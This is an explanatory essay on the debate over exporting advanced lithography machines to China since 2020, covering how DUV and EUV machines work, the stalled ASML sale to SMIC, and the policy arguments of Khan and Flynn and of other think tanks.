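# Chipmaking Machines as Dual-Use Goods: The Debate over China's Access to Lithography since 2020

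## How chip-printing machines work and why they count as dual-use goods

Lithography is the step in chipmaking that uses light to print circuit patterns onto a thin disc of silicon. Every chip factory, or fab, needs lithography machines, whether its chips go into phones, cars, data centres or missiles. One Dutch company, ASML, sells most of the advanced ones. Since 2018 the United States has worked to keep the best machines out of China because American officials fear what China's armed forces could do with the chips. It first pressed the Dutch government and later introduced rules of its own. Chinese diplomats object that this turns trade into politics.

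In an April 2020 paper for the Brookings Institution, *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, Khan and Flynn (2020) urged the United States, the Netherlands and Japan to stop all sales to China of the tools for making advanced chips. Much of the dispute since then has been about what a given machine can print, at what cost, and which government has the power to forbid its sale.

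### Printing a wafer

A wafer starts as a slice from a bar of 99.99% pure silicon. *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing* (Li, 2023), an introduction on ASML's website, describes the next steps. One machine deposits a thin film of conducting, insulating or semiconducting material on the wafer, and another coats the film with photoresist, a light-sensitive substance. The wafer then enters the lithography machine, which is essentially a projector (ASML, *Lithography principles*). Light shines through a mask, a plate that carries the pattern of one layer of the chip, and the optics shrink the image and focus it on the photoresist. The machine then shifts the wafer slightly and prints the pattern again.

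In the most common type of resist, the areas hit by light become soluble. The fab washes them away, and an etching machine uses gas or liquid chemicals to cut into the uncovered material. For some layers, another machine fires charged atoms into the silicon to adjust how well it conducts, which forms transistors, the chip's switches. The fab then strips off the remaining resist and starts on the next layer. A chip has dozens of layers, and going from design to production takes thousands of steps and can last more than three months. At the end, a diamond saw cuts the wafer into a few dozen to several thousand chips.

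Lithography machines are one of many kinds of equipment used to make chips, and few companies make any of it. ASML's two rivals in lithography are the Japanese firms Nikon and Canon. Canon concentrates on less demanding layers, and in 2020 Khan and Flynn counted only ASML and Nikon as sellers of machines for mass production at 90 nanometres (nm, millionths of a millimetre) and below. The American firms Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA and the Japanese firm Tokyo Electron dominate much of the rest of the equipment market. Lam, for example, is strongest in etching, and KLA in inspection and measurement. By Khan and Flynn's figures, the United States, the Netherlands and Japan together held over 90% of the world market for chipmaking tools, while China produced about 2%. These tools account for 70–80% of the $10–20 billion cost of a new fab, according to *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment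 Export Controls*, a 2026 overview by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank.

### What sets the size of a feature

How fine a line a lithography machine can print follows from a short formula, the Rayleigh criterion, which ASML gives as

CD = k1 × λ / NA

CD, the critical dimension, is the size of the smallest feature the machine can print. λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how much light the optics can collect and focus. The coefficient k1 covers everything else about the process, from the design of the mask to how it is lit. Engineers can lower k1, but not below its physical limit of 0.25.

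For decades the industry printed smaller features mainly by shortening the wavelength of the light. The first machines that ASML's *Light and lasers* describes used blue light of 436 nm from mercury lamps and printed features of about 1,000 nm. Ultraviolet lamps at 365 nm eventually reached 220 nm. Later machines used lasers that produce deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, first at 248 nm and then at 193 nm. The wavelength stayed at 193 nm for years, and engineers worked on increasing the aperture instead. In air the aperture cannot exceed 1. In 2003 ASML developed a machine that projects the light through a layer of water between lens and wafer, which raised the aperture to 1.35, according to ASML's *Lenses and mirrors*. Engineers call these immersion machines, and they call DUV machines without the water "dry".

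For an immersion machine at the physical limit the formula gives

0.25 × 193 nm / 1.35 = 35.7 nm

ASML says 193 nm light can print features as small as 38 nm, which corresponds to a k1 of about 0.27. That leaves almost no room to print finer detail in a single exposure with this light.

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines start from a wavelength of 13.5 nm, and with the standard aperture of 0.33 the same sum comes to

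0.25 × 13.5 nm / 0.33 = 10.2 nm

In practice, EUV machines print features as small as 13 nm, according to ASML's *EUV lithography systems*. A newer type with an aperture of 0.55 prints features as small as 8 nm, and TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* noted in 2026 that Intel now uses it in volume production. EUV machines have a much smaller aperture than immersion machines, but their wavelength is fourteen times shorter, which more than compensates.

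Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light is hard to make. A generator inside the machine shoots out droplets of molten tin, each about 25 thousandths of a millimetre across, at 70 metres per second. One laser pulse flattens each droplet, and a stronger one vaporises it into a plasma that emits light at the right wavelength. This happens 50,000 times a second. Nearly all materials, including glass and air, absorb EUV light, so the machine uses mirrors instead of lenses and keeps the light in a vacuum. ASML spent more than €6 billion and 17 years developing the technology, and no other company sells an EUV machine. Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* puts the price of the current standard model at roughly $180 million.

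Fabs that own EUV machines still buy older DUV machines, which cost less to buy and maintain. They use EUV for the most intricate layers and DUV for the rest. ASML's *DUV lithography systems* describes the immersion models as "the workhorses of the industry" and says the newest can process more than 6,000 wafers a day. This overlap complicates export policy because refusing to sell immersion machines also affects a large amount of ordinary production, while refusing to sell EUV machines affects only the most advanced chips.

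None of these resolutions is close to the "5 nm" or "3 nm" in chipmakers' announcements. Those numbers are labels for a generation of chips, called a node, and long ago stopped being measurements. When Intel moved to its 22 nm node in 2011, its transistors had gates 26 nm long and fins 8 nm wide, according to IEEE Spectrum's *A Better Way to Measure Progress in Semiconductors*, also titled *The Node Is Nonsense*. The Intel veteran Paolo Gargini told the magazine that the number had by then "absolutely no meaning". Engineers compare processes by pitch, the distance from one feature to the next identical one. The article explains that the two most important pitches are the distance between neighbouring transistor gates and the distance between neighbouring wires. In the industry's roadmap, a 7 nm chip has gates 54 nm apart and wires 36 nm apart.

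Policy writing often treats the node label as a literal measurement. Khan and Flynn wrote that a transistor in the best chips of 2020 "measures only 5 nanometers". The error barely affects their argument, since smaller labels do mean denser chips. It matters more when a government writes a node into law, because someone then has to define what the number refers to.

### Multi-patterning

An immersion machine that prints 38 nm lines separated by 38 nm gaps produces a pitch of 76 nm, about twice what the wires of a 7 nm chip require. Fabs use multi-patterning to reach the finer pitch. In the simplest version, the fab prints every second line, etches it, coats the wafer again and prints the missing lines in between. The second exposure has to land precisely in the gaps of the first, so the method depends on overlay, the accuracy with which a machine places one pattern on top of another. Raaijmakers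 reported in *ASML reduces DUV overlay error to 1 nanometer* that the overlay error of immersion machines fell from 3 nm in 2010 to 1 nm in a later model, the NXT:2050i, while their speed rose from 175 to 295 wafers an hour.

A second method, described by Yang, Ren and colleagues (2026) in *Circuit-Guided Exploration of Design Rules and Manufacturing Options for Advanced Technology Nodes*, avoids most of the alignment problem. The fab prints a set of lines that serve only as scaffolding, deposits a film that clings to both sides of each line, and then removes the scaffolding. This leaves two thin walls in place of each line, which halves the pitch. Repeating the procedure with the walls as scaffolding halves the pitch again. Deposition and etching machines perform the extra steps, so a country that wants to use the method needs good ones.

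The first two rows of the table follow from ASML's figure of 38 nm. The other rows and the cost ratings come from Yang and colleagues, who work at Fudan University and a semiconductor company in Shanghai.

| Way of printing | Finest pitch of parallel lines | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Immersion, single exposure | 76 nm | not rated |
| Immersion, pitch halved once | 38 nm | not rated |
| Immersion, pitch halved twice | 20 nm | medium |
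| EUV, aperture 0.33, single exposure | 26 nm | high |
| EUV, aperture 0.55, single exposure | 16 nm | very high |

On this measure, an immersion machine with two rounds of halving beats a standard EUV machine with one exposure, so it is physically possible to make advanced chips with older machines. But the figures apply only to parallel lines running in one direction. A working circuit needs those lines cut in the right places, which takes more masks and exposures, and each added step increases the risk of ruining the wafer. The cost ratings cover only the patterning route and exclude the cost of failed chips.

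*The Lithography Loophole*, a 2026 report by Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, says that a 7 nm processor goes through more than 80 lithography steps and that a fab without EUV must use double or quadruple patterning on the dozen or so most critical layers. It estimates that Chinese fabs spend one and a half to two times as many machine-hours on each wafer as the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC does with EUV. China's largest chipmaker, Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), has accepted the extra machine time, and it was selling 7 nm chips by 2022 without any EUV machines.

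### Two steps from a weapon

A dual-use good is a product with both civilian and military uses. Lithography machines fit this definition only indirectly, because they make chips that other companies build into products, some of which are weapons or help to design them. As examples, Khan and Flynn list supercomputers, which are used to break codes and design hypersonic and nuclear weapons, along with autonomous drones, surveillance tools and artificial intelligence.

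Export officials usually ask what the buyer will do with the goods, which is hard to answer for a chip-printing machine. SMIC is a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. It could truthfully say that it prints whatever its customers order, and those customers may change many times over the life of a machine. Even the purpose of a finished chip is not always clear. WorldECR's *US puts pressure on Netherlands to block 'sensitive technology' exports to China* (2020), in its account of the ASML case, quotes an entry in the international control list that covers custom chips precisely because their function, or the equipment they will go into, is unknown.

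Dual use also makes motives hard to judge. A government that withholds chipmaking tools slows both a rival's weapons programmes and its phone industry, and outsiders cannot easily tell which it meant to slow. *ASML looks to future as focus falls on China-US tension* (2020), an article on the trade site optics.org, said it was unclear whether Washington worried about military use or simply wanted to hold back Chinese technologies such as 5G. Khan and Flynn would have seen little conflict between the two, since on their account the same advanced chips serve both purposes.

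### The export-control instruments

The Wassenaar Arrangement is the common starting point for export controls in the countries that make the tools. It replaced COCOM, the Cold War committee for Western export controls, in 1996, according to eeNews Europe's *US lobbied hard to deny China EUV lithography*. Khan (2020), in *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China*, a survey for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes it as a voluntary association of 42 states that agree on a list of goods to control. The list includes more than 150 semiconductor products and more than 20 types of chipmaking tools, among them EUV machines. The arrangement itself bans nothing, so each member writes the list into its own law and decides its own cases. China is not a member. IAPS points out that Russia's membership limits what the group can add to the list, because every change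 needs consensus.

In the Netherlands the list takes effect through the European Union's dual-use regulation, which harmonises the controls agreed in Wassenaar and similar bodies for all member states. National governments still decide on individual sales. Sigrid Kaag, then the Dutch trade minister, described the system on 1 April 2020 in *Vragen van de leden Weverling en Wiersma* (2020), a reply to two members of parliament. The Dutch government examines exports case by case before shipment. The regulation lets member states add their own controls, and members of the World Trade Organization can invoke an exception for essential security interests. The Netherlands has since used national controls to require licences for many immersion machines too.

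A licence is the government's permission for a particular export, and it can expire. Officials can also set a policy for reviewing a whole class of applications. The strictest common policy is a presumption of denial, under which they refuse a licence unless the exporter gives a good reason to approve it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, administers the Commerce Control List, the American counterpart to the European list. The American list largely copies the Wassenaar list. In 2020 it covered EUV machines and some deposition tools but no etching or process-control equipment, by Khan's account, and BIS approved most applications to export to China. American exports of chipmaking tools to China more than doubled between 2014 and 2019.

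Other controls depend on the buyer or the use. BIS keeps an Entity List of organisations that may receive American goods only under licence, even goods that anyone else could buy freely. About 180 Chinese entities were on it in October 2020. In 2018 BIS listed the memory-chip maker Fujian Jinhua over the alleged theft of trade secrets from the American firm Micron. The company had just built a $6 billion plant and was installing its tools. Applied Materials staff left on the day of the announcement, and engineers from KLA, Lam and ASML soon followed. Fujian Jinhua halted operations the next year. Khan suggests that ASML, though Dutch, may have withdrawn its engineers because a lithography machine is of little use without the American equipment around it.

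Two further rules extend American law to goods made abroad. Under the de minimis rule, a foreign product needs an American licence if controlled American parts make up more than a set share of its value, which is 25% for most goods bound for China. The foreign direct product rule applies to a product if its maker used certain American technology, software or equipment. In 2020 BIS wrote a version that cut off Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, from chips made with American tools at any fab in the world. The foreign direct product rule could in principle also apply to ASML, whose subsidiary Cymer builds light sources in California. Kaag told parliament that no EU country had anything comparable to the de minimis rule, and that neither the Netherlands nor the EU planned to introduce it.

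### The licence that ran out

SMIC ordered an EUV machine from ASML in April 2018, according to the South China Morning Post's *Dutch chip maker ASML denies reports delayed China order is due to US pressure*. ASML has never publicly named the customer. The Dutch government granted a licence that year, and the United States began campaigning against the sale soon afterwards. Most of what the public knows about the campaign comes from anonymous sources in Reuters' January 2020 article *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*.

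American officials first looked for a way to block the $150 million sale themselves. The Commerce Department audited the machine but found that American parts made up less than 25% of its value, so officials tried to persuade the Dutch government to stop the sale instead. The two governments held at least four rounds of talks, and defence officials met at the Dutch embassy in Washington in late 2018 and January 2019. In June 2019 the secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, urged the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, to stop the sale. The licence expired unused on 30 June. When Rutte visited the White House on 18 July, officials gave him an intelligence report on what might happen if China acquired the technology. The Dutch government issued no new licence during the eight weeks when it would normally have considered a renewal.

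Reuters concluded that the pressure appeared to have worked, and the timing supports this, though the Dutch government refused to discuss the case. ASML disputed the conclusion, and its spokeswoman said in November 2019 that the company "just follows the law" and was waiting for an answer to its application, while SMIC said the delivery was still at the ["paperwork" stage](South China Morning Post).

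The Netherlands had not formally refused a licence. One licence had expired and an application was still unanswered when Khan and Flynn wrote of a "Dutch export ban" in April 2020. The effect was the same as a ban, because ASML could not ship without a licence and SMIC had no other supplier.

By January 2020 the United States and China were both arguing their cases in the Dutch press. The American ambassador, Pete Hoekstra, confirmed that his country was pressing the Netherlands to refuse ASML an export licence for China. He called EUV "extremely sensitive technology which does not belong in certain places", as translated in DutchNews.nl's *US ambassador confirms pressure to refuse ASML export licence for China* (2020). The Chinese ambassador, Xu Hong, warned that relations would suffer if the Netherlands let its trade become political. The Dutch foreign ministry said only that it weighs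 economic and security interests in such decisions, WorldECR reported.

The delay initially cost ASML little. Its chief executive, Peter Wennink, told reporters that month that it would have "zero impact" on the company's finances because other customers would take the machines. ASML had sold 26 EUV systems in 2019 for €2.8 billion, out of total sales of €11.8 billion, and expected to ship 35 in 2020. It also kept selling older machines to China and expected those sales to grow.

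The block on EUV has outlasted the governments that arranged it. In June 2026 Bloomberg reported American concern that EUV technology might have reached China despite the block. In *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)*, the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerdsma (2026), answered that the authorities saw no reason for enforcement at the time, and declined to say whether Washington had shared any evidence.

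In early 2020, though, American officials could not be sure that the Dutch would hold out. The Commerce Department was considering lowering the 25% threshold, which could have brought ASML's machines under American law. Two members of the Dutch parliament asked about such plans in February, and on 1 April Kaag replied that the cabinet would wait for Washington's formal position.

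## The Brookings paper of April 2020

While the Dutch cabinet waited to hear from Washington, Saif Khan and Carrick Flynn, two researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argued for a much broader refusal. Khan had studied physics and worked as an intellectual property attorney. Flynn, also a lawyer, had been founding assistant director of the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford. Brookings published their paper in a series on China that it produced partly with CSET. The argument is only nine pages long, and several assumptions behind its main estimate appear only in the notes.

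### From chips to machines

Khan and Flynn start from the cost of computing. They took a chip with 90.7 billion transistors, modelled on an Nvidia graphics processor, and worked out what it would cost to make at each node and run for three years. At older nodes, the same number of transistors takes up more silicon, and the chip is slower. In a follow-up, *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (2021), Khan estimated that a country that could make only chips coarser than 16 nm would pay about five times as much as for 5 nm chips, and one stuck above 45 nm would pay 25 times as much.

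They infer that anyone who wants to compete in AI, supercomputing or mass surveillance needs chips at or near the leading edge. That is convincing for work that keeps thousands of processors busy for months, but less so for a missile or a radar, which needs few chips and whose buyer worries less about the price. Khan seems to have recognized this problem, since in 2021 he advised governments to keep their controls on electron-beam lithography, which is too slow for mass production, because China could use it to make small batches of chips for its military.

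In 2019, 94 companies could make, or planned to make, chips at 180 nm or finer. The number fell to 20 at 32 nm and to three at 7 nm: Intel, Samsung and TSMC. Each generation needs a more expensive fab, and companies that cannot sell enough chips to pay for one drop out. Khan and Flynn conclude that the market can support only a handful of leading fabs, so any that China builds will take business from the United States, Taiwan or South Korea.

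China's share of world fab capacity had risen from 8% in 2007 to 15%, and SMIC had begun to make small numbers of 14 nm chips. State support equalled more than 40% of SMIC's revenue, compared with 1–3% for the three leaders. Khan and Flynn doubted that subsidies alone would make SMIC a leader, since the $18.8 billion that Beijing had allocated nationally by 2018 was little more than half what TSMC was investing in new fabs. But progress at the leading edge was slowing, which gave a subsidised follower time to catch up.

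SMIC's progress depended on imported machines. China made few of its own and spent little on developing them. Of the first $12.7 billion from one state fund, 65% went to fabs and 8% to tools and materials. Khan and Flynn thought a complete Chinese tool industry was a long way off because central planners would waste money, experienced engineers were scarce, the machines were extremely complex, and the established firms had a long head start. They added in a note that SMIC had lured perhaps a thousand engineers from Taiwan's chip industry, at no legal risk to the engineers, but that Taiwan has no significant tool industry to recruit from. Once the United States, Japan and the Netherlands put export controls on the machines, engineers from those countries would break the law by offering their expertise on them in China.

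If the three countries withhold the machines, China has to keep importing its advanced chips, and the democracies that make those chips can decide who gets them. Khan and Flynn wanted ordinary commercial buyers in China to keep their supply while the armed forces and surveillance agencies lost theirs. They warned that restricting chips before the tool controls had worked might be a mistake, because Chinese fabs would supply substitutes.

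This plan moves the dual-use problem from the machine to the chip, where it is arguably harder to solve. Lindsey Ford, who interviewed Khan that month for the Brookings podcast episode *Global China's Advanced Technology Ambitions* (2020), pointed out that it is often hard to tell how a civilian product will be used in China. Khan granted that there was "no precise solution". He proposed close scrutiny of state bodies, supercomputer projects and large data centres. Under his proposal, any private company caught working with the military would lose access to all chips from democracies, and he hoped the fear of discovery would deter the rest.

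He had a commercial reason for not going further. Intel, AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm earned between a quarter and two-thirds of their revenue in China, which helped pay for their research. Still, a chip is far easier to resell than a machine that fills a room, and neither author estimated how many chips would reach the military.

### What they wanted to refuse

Khan and Flynn gave the highest priority to lithography equipment able to make chips at 45 nm or finer. This includes EUV machines, but the larger change concerned the immersion machines that ASML and Nikon sell. Governments required licences for some of this equipment and usually granted them. Khan and Flynn wanted a presumption of denial instead.

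According to the Brookings paper, the control lists covered every EUV machine but missed the more advanced immersion machines. Khan's 2021 report went further and classed China's access to immersion machines as entirely uncontrolled. Governments can refuse a licence only where one is required, so the lists would have to change before the presumption of denial could apply to those machines.

Other kinds of equipment came next on the paper's list. Controls on ion implanters, which fire charged atoms into the silicon, would need the cooperation of Taiwan as well as the United States and Japan. Controls on some etching tools would need South Korea's. The three governments that could block lithography therefore could not block everything on the list by themselves.

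Khan and Flynn expected toolmakers to lose little in the long run, and suggested joint research funding to help them in the meantime. They reasoned that world demand for chips does not depend on where fabs are located, so if China builds fewer, other countries will build more and buy the same machines. They cited Wennink's assurance that ASML would find other customers. He was talking about EUV machines, which few companies could use and only ASML could supply.

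Immersion machines and the tools used with them were a larger business. Khan later projected that fabs in China would spend $9.6 billion in 2021 on equipment for chips at 45 nm and below. Applied Materials earned 29% of its revenue in China, Nikon 28% and ASML 15%. He acknowledged that Chinese subsidies encouraged extra purchases. No fab elsewhere would replace those purchases, because chip demand had never justified them.

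### How the main estimate works

The paper's best-known figures show how China's share of world fab capacity would change if it lost all its capacity at 45 nm and finer. The first two rows below count Chinese-owned fabs. The other two count every fab in China and assume that the allies spare the American, Taiwanese and South Korean ones.

| Share of world capacity | Before controls | After controls |
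|---|---|---|
| Chinese-owned fabs, by wafers | 15.2% | 10.6% |
| Chinese-owned fabs, by transistors | 3.0% | 0.2% |
| All fabs in China, by wafers | 22.6% | 18.0% |
| All fabs in China, by transistors | 6.1% | 3.3% |

The industry usually measures capacity in wafers per month, which counts a wafer of crude chips the same as a wafer of advanced processors. Khan and Flynn's weighted measure counts the transistors on the wafers instead. Suppose two fabs each process 10,000 wafers a month and one is three generations ahead. Transistor density roughly doubles with each generation, so the newer fab fits 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times as many transistors on a wafer. The newer fab then has half of the two fabs' combined capacity by wafers but eight ninths, or 89%, by transistors.

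The weighting explains why the two results look so different. If world capacity stays the same, China loses 4.6 of its 15.2 points by wafers, or about 30%. By transistors it loses 2.8 of its 3.0 points, about 93%. Both can be true only if a wafer from the fabs that close carries far more transistors than a wafer from the fabs that survive:

(2.8 / 4.6) / (0.2 / 10.6) ≈ 32

Since 0.2% is a rounded figure, the ratio could be anywhere from about 25 to 44. A ratio of 32 means five doublings, or five generations, which is a plausible gap between China's newer fabs and its old ones, so the figures are consistent. They also show the limits of the policy, because China would still process more than a tenth of the world's wafers, and no allied control on exported chips could restrict what it made from them.

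The treatment of foreign-owned plants matters almost as much, and Khan and Flynn called the choice difficult. They suggested letting existing plants buy tools but refusing equipment for upgrades and new buildings. Fabs in China would then keep more than half of their transistor output. The fall to 0.2% applies to Chinese companies, and production in China as a whole would shrink much less.

Two assumptions in the notes probably make the estimated fall from 15.2% to 10.6% too steep. Many sites make several generations of chips at once, but the industry database did not give the proportions, so Khan and Flynn treated each site as if it worked entirely at its finest node. In their scenario, a site that makes a fifth of its wafers at 40 nm and the rest at 90 nm would disappear entirely, although its dry lithography machines could go on printing the 90 nm chips. They also included nodes that a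 company had only planned.

The effect on the weighted figures is harder to judge because the same shortcut also inflates the output of Taiwan, South Korea and the United States. The authors suspected an overestimate for SMIC, since they considered much of its 14 nm capacity "aspirational".

The projected fall in China's share depends more on the assumption about repair. A ban on new machines stops China from adding capacity, but its share falls this far only if the machines it already owns stop working. Khan and Flynn assumed that these machines would stop working once foreign companies withdrew their repair services, but they gave no date. Their evidence was the large trade in refurbished machines, which they took as a sign that upkeep is difficult and expensive. The same trade also suggests that the machines can keep working for many years after their first owners sell them.

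By January 2021 Khan had become more careful. He wrote that China's advanced capacity would "freeze in place or even shrink", but he called the failure of repairs, which could take years, the more speculative part. If the capacity merely froze, China would at first keep its 3% of the world's transistor output, and its share would decline only as other countries built new fabs.

### The precedent of Fujian Jinhua

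The paper cited Fujian Jinhua as an example of a faster collapse. The memory-chip maker halted operations after BIS added it to the Entity List and its foreign engineers left, which the paper treated as evidence that Chinese fabs could not find domestic substitutes.

The case shows how heavily a new fab depends on its toolmakers. Fujian Jinhua was still receiving its machines and getting them to run, which is when a fab most needs outside engineers. But SMIC had been running its machines for years and had staff who knew them, so its fabs might keep going long after the foreign engineers had left. The precedent is therefore weak evidence of how quickly working machines would wear out.

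The official reason for the listing also had little to do with Chinese weapons. BIS feared that the plant's output threatened "the long term economic viability of U.S. suppliers" of memory chips for American military systems, according to the statement quoted in *The Art of Balancing Economic and National Security* (Layton, 2020). By that reasoning, almost any strong Chinese competitor to an American defence supplier could be listed.

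### The forecasts

Some claims from this period were specific enough to check against later events. Khan and Flynn wrote that without EUV machines Chinese fabs would not get beyond 7 nm "for the foreseeable future", and that China's chances of building a complete tool industry were "bleak". Khan went further on the podcast, saying that China probably could not mass-produce chips at all with only its own tools, and that if it managed to within five years, the technology might be decades old. In 2021 he gave CSET's estimate that China would need at least ten years to develop a commercial EUV machine and might never succeed, though he allowed that "a surprise is possible".

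The 7 nm limit allowed for the chips SMIC later made for Huawei on immersion machines. The forecasts about Chinese tools have been more contentious, partly because critics argue that refusing to export tools to China speeds up its own toolmaking.

### Other positions in 2020

Few people disputed the market shares. *Countering China's Technonationalism* (2020), a commentary published the same month by the Center for a New American Security, put the same three countries' share of the tool market at 90% and also urged democracies to rethink their high-tech exports. People disagreed about whom the controls would hurt, which governments had to take part, and how long China could be held back.

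James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) was most concerned about the damage to American companies. In CSIS's *Managing Semiconductor Exports to China*, published in May 2020, he wrote that the United States could slow China's chip industry but could not stop it, "any more than it stopped Japan or Korea", and that overly broad restrictions would hurt America more than China. When Washington banned exports of satellite components to China, he recalled, foreign companies designed the American parts out of their products and found other suppliers. He therefore wanted to keep allowing sales of commodity chips, even to Huawei. Restricting memory chips, for instance, would in his view hand a protected market to the state-backed newcomer Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC).

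On tools, however, Lewis's position was close to Khan and Flynn's. He would have blocked sales to Chinese companies but allowed sales to American and Japanese firms with fabs in China. He argued that the machines were too complex to divert and that more than 20 years of exports to American-owned fabs there had produced no case of diversion. He also called Fujian Jinhua a good precedent, though for a different purpose: penalising the theft of trade secrets, of which the company was accused.

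Lewis differed from Khan and Flynn on what the policy would achieve. They thought that denying China the machines could keep it dependent for the foreseeable future. Lewis thought the policy would buy time, in which case its value depends on what the United States does with the delay. He wanted Washington to spend billions of dollars on training engineers and attracting fabs.

Stephen Ezell of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), another Washington think tank, cared more about who imposed the controls. In *An Allied Approach to Semiconductor Leadership*, Ezell (2020) urged the United States to give up unilateral controls. It should not restrict goods that foreign competitors could supply, and it should lift a control on an emerging technology once others had caught up. He proposed that the chip-producing democracies form their own group outside the Wassenaar Arrangement,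 whose members must agree unanimously, which can delay a listing until the technology has advanced.

Khan and Flynn had said little about how the allies would impose their own controls. Ezell thought several of them, including Japan and the Netherlands, would first have to rewrite their laws, because existing law gave them no authority to impose controls outside the international regimes. This seems too strong for the Netherlands, since European rules already let member states add their own controls, as Kaag had explained.

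Ezell also gave a recent example of how customers react to an unreliable supplier. In 2019 Japan took South Korea off its list of preferred trading partners, which threatened the supply of three chemicals that Korean chipmakers could hardly do without. Japan was soon approving shipments promptly again, but Korean companies had started to look for other suppliers and their government was putting $4 billion into supply industries. Khan and Flynn's plan rests on the belief that lithography is different because China has no other supplier and could not build the machines itself. That was a fair description of EUV machines in 2020, but the argument was weaker for simpler tools, where Khan himself thought China's prospects were better.

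Ezell also warned that governments that use security controls for economic ends invite retaliation in kind. Khan and Flynn could be criticized on this ground because they counted the shift of fabs to the United States, Taiwan and South Korea among the benefits of their plan. In 2021 Khan added that governments should not use controls for purely economic objectives.

### Layton's three camps

By the autumn of 2020 the literature was large enough for Layton to review ten organisations' positions and sort them into camps.

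| Camp | Organisations | What they wanted, in Layton's account |
|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | Eurasia Group, ITIF, the Semiconductor Industry Association, the trade association SEMI, the US International Trade Commission | Keep selling chips and tools, with only the older dual-use limits |
| Balanced approach | CSET, CSIS, President Obama's science advisers | Refuse tools to Chinese firms, but perhaps not to American firms in China |
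| Technology decoupling | American Enterprise Institute, National Bureau of Asian Research | Wind down economic ties in strategic technologies |

The labels are rough. ITIF is classed among the opponents of restrictions even though Ezell had asked for allied controls, as Layton's own summary of Ezell's report shows. One of the two papers in the decoupling camp did not discuss semiconductors specifically. The labels also make Khan and Flynn's proposal look moderate by placing a plan to shut down most of China's advanced chipmaking halfway between two extremes.

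Layton had co-founded an advocacy group, China Tech Threat, and used her review to argue that BIS should put SMIC, YMTC and another memory-chip maker, ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), on the Entity List. Bloomberg's *Dell Micron Backed a Group Raising Alarms on Rivals China Ties* (2024) identified two corporate backers of the group. Layton told Bloomberg that the group did not disclose its partners because the Chinese government targets people and companies that disagree with it.

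NOTUS's *Are America's Tech Companies Fanning the Flames of Anti-China Sentiment?* traced some of the group's documents to employees of DCI Group, a Washington public affairs firm that has represented Dell in several state capitals. Strand said that neither Dell nor Micron was a paying client of his Danish consultancy, where Layton was a senior vice president. Micron has a clear interest because it makes memory chips, as do YMTC and CXMT. That interest is a good reason to check Layton's evidence about military ties against other sources, though it does not make the evidence wrong.

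Two of her points hold up well regardless of who paid for them. Washington had pressed the Dutch to stop a sale by ASML while American toolmakers went on selling to China, and Layton thought this damaged its credibility with the allies whose help it needed. She also rejected the idea, on which Lewis and the Brookings paper both partly relied, that China would slow its drive for self-sufficiency as long as it could buy foreign chips. Beijing's plans support her second point. According to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, the technical roadmap for Made in China 2025, the country's industrial plan, called for Chinese-made immersion machines before 2025 and EUV machines before 2030.

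### From CSET to the commission

In January 2021 CSET published two longer reports. In *The Semiconductor Supply Chain*, Khan, Mann and Peterson (2021) assessed how competitive each country was at each stage of production. Khan's *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* used that work to develop policy options and reconsidered what to restrict.

| Controls on tools for | Cost of the chips China could still make, compared with 5 nm | Chinese tool purchases affected, 2021 projection | Khan's verdict |
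|---|---|---|---|
| 45 nm and finer | 25 times | $9.6 billion | Moderately effective in the near term |
| 28 nm and finer | 13 times | $7.5 billion | Highly effective, at least in the near term |
| 16 nm and finer | 5 times | $1.1 billion | Highly effective in the medium or long term |
| 5 nm and finer | Less than twice | None | Highly effective in the long term, but perhaps too limited |

Khan now called the 45 nm line that he and Flynn had recommended nine months earlier "the boldest available option". China already had substantial capacity at that level, so new controls would do little to reduce its supply of such chips. Khan thought a line at 28 or 16 nm would hold up better. Setting it at 16 nm instead of 28 nm would reduce the affected purchases by about 85%.

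Fabs need immersion lithography for both 28 nm and 16 nm chips. A government that wants to allow 28 nm production but prevent 16 nm production therefore has to police what a fab does with its machines, or control other equipment that only the 16 nm process requires.

Khan also attached more conditions than the Brookings paper did. Like Ezell, he argued that governments should impose controls only together with every other producing country, and only on items that China could not make. He wanted Congress to check that officials were actually refusing licences. He also wanted controls on technical data, so that foreign companies could not repair machines already in China. He thought China might retaliate by limiting exports of rare earths or gallium, both of which chipmakers use, but judged drastic action unlikely because it would drive supply chains out of the country.

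The paper suggested that the United States offer to relax the stricter controls if China ended its chip subsidies, which fits badly with the security argument. An immersion machine is equally useful to a weapons programme whether or not China subsidises its chip industry, so the offer makes sense only if part of the aim is commercial.

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress created in 2018 to advise on federal policy, soon made a similar recommendation. Its members included the chief executive of Oracle and senior figures from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, according to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*. In its final report, in 2021, the commission called on the State and Commerce Departments to work with the Netherlands and Japan on a common licensing policy. NSCAI's *Technology Protection*, the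 official summary of the relevant chapter, recommends a presumption of denial for exports to China and names EUV and immersion machines in particular. Paul van Gerven's *US report recommends sinking more ASML exports to China* gives the cut-off as 16 nm.

The commission also wanted export controls to serve a broader purpose. According to Ezell, American controls had traditionally aimed to keep particular technologies from weapons programmes and human rights abusers. The commissioners also wanted to use them to slow a rival's efforts to build whole industries in sensitive technologies. The reasoning, countries, machines and licensing rule all match those in the Brookings paper. It is harder to say whether the commission took the idea from Khan and Flynn, because others had identified the same weak point and American officials had been pressing the Dutch since 2018.

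McGuire (2025), by then at the Council on Foreign Relations, told a House subcommittee that he had helped develop export control policies at the commission and later at the State Department and the White House. In early 2021, the recommendation had not yet affected what ASML could sell. Van Gerven noted that only its EUV machines were off limits to Chinese buyers.

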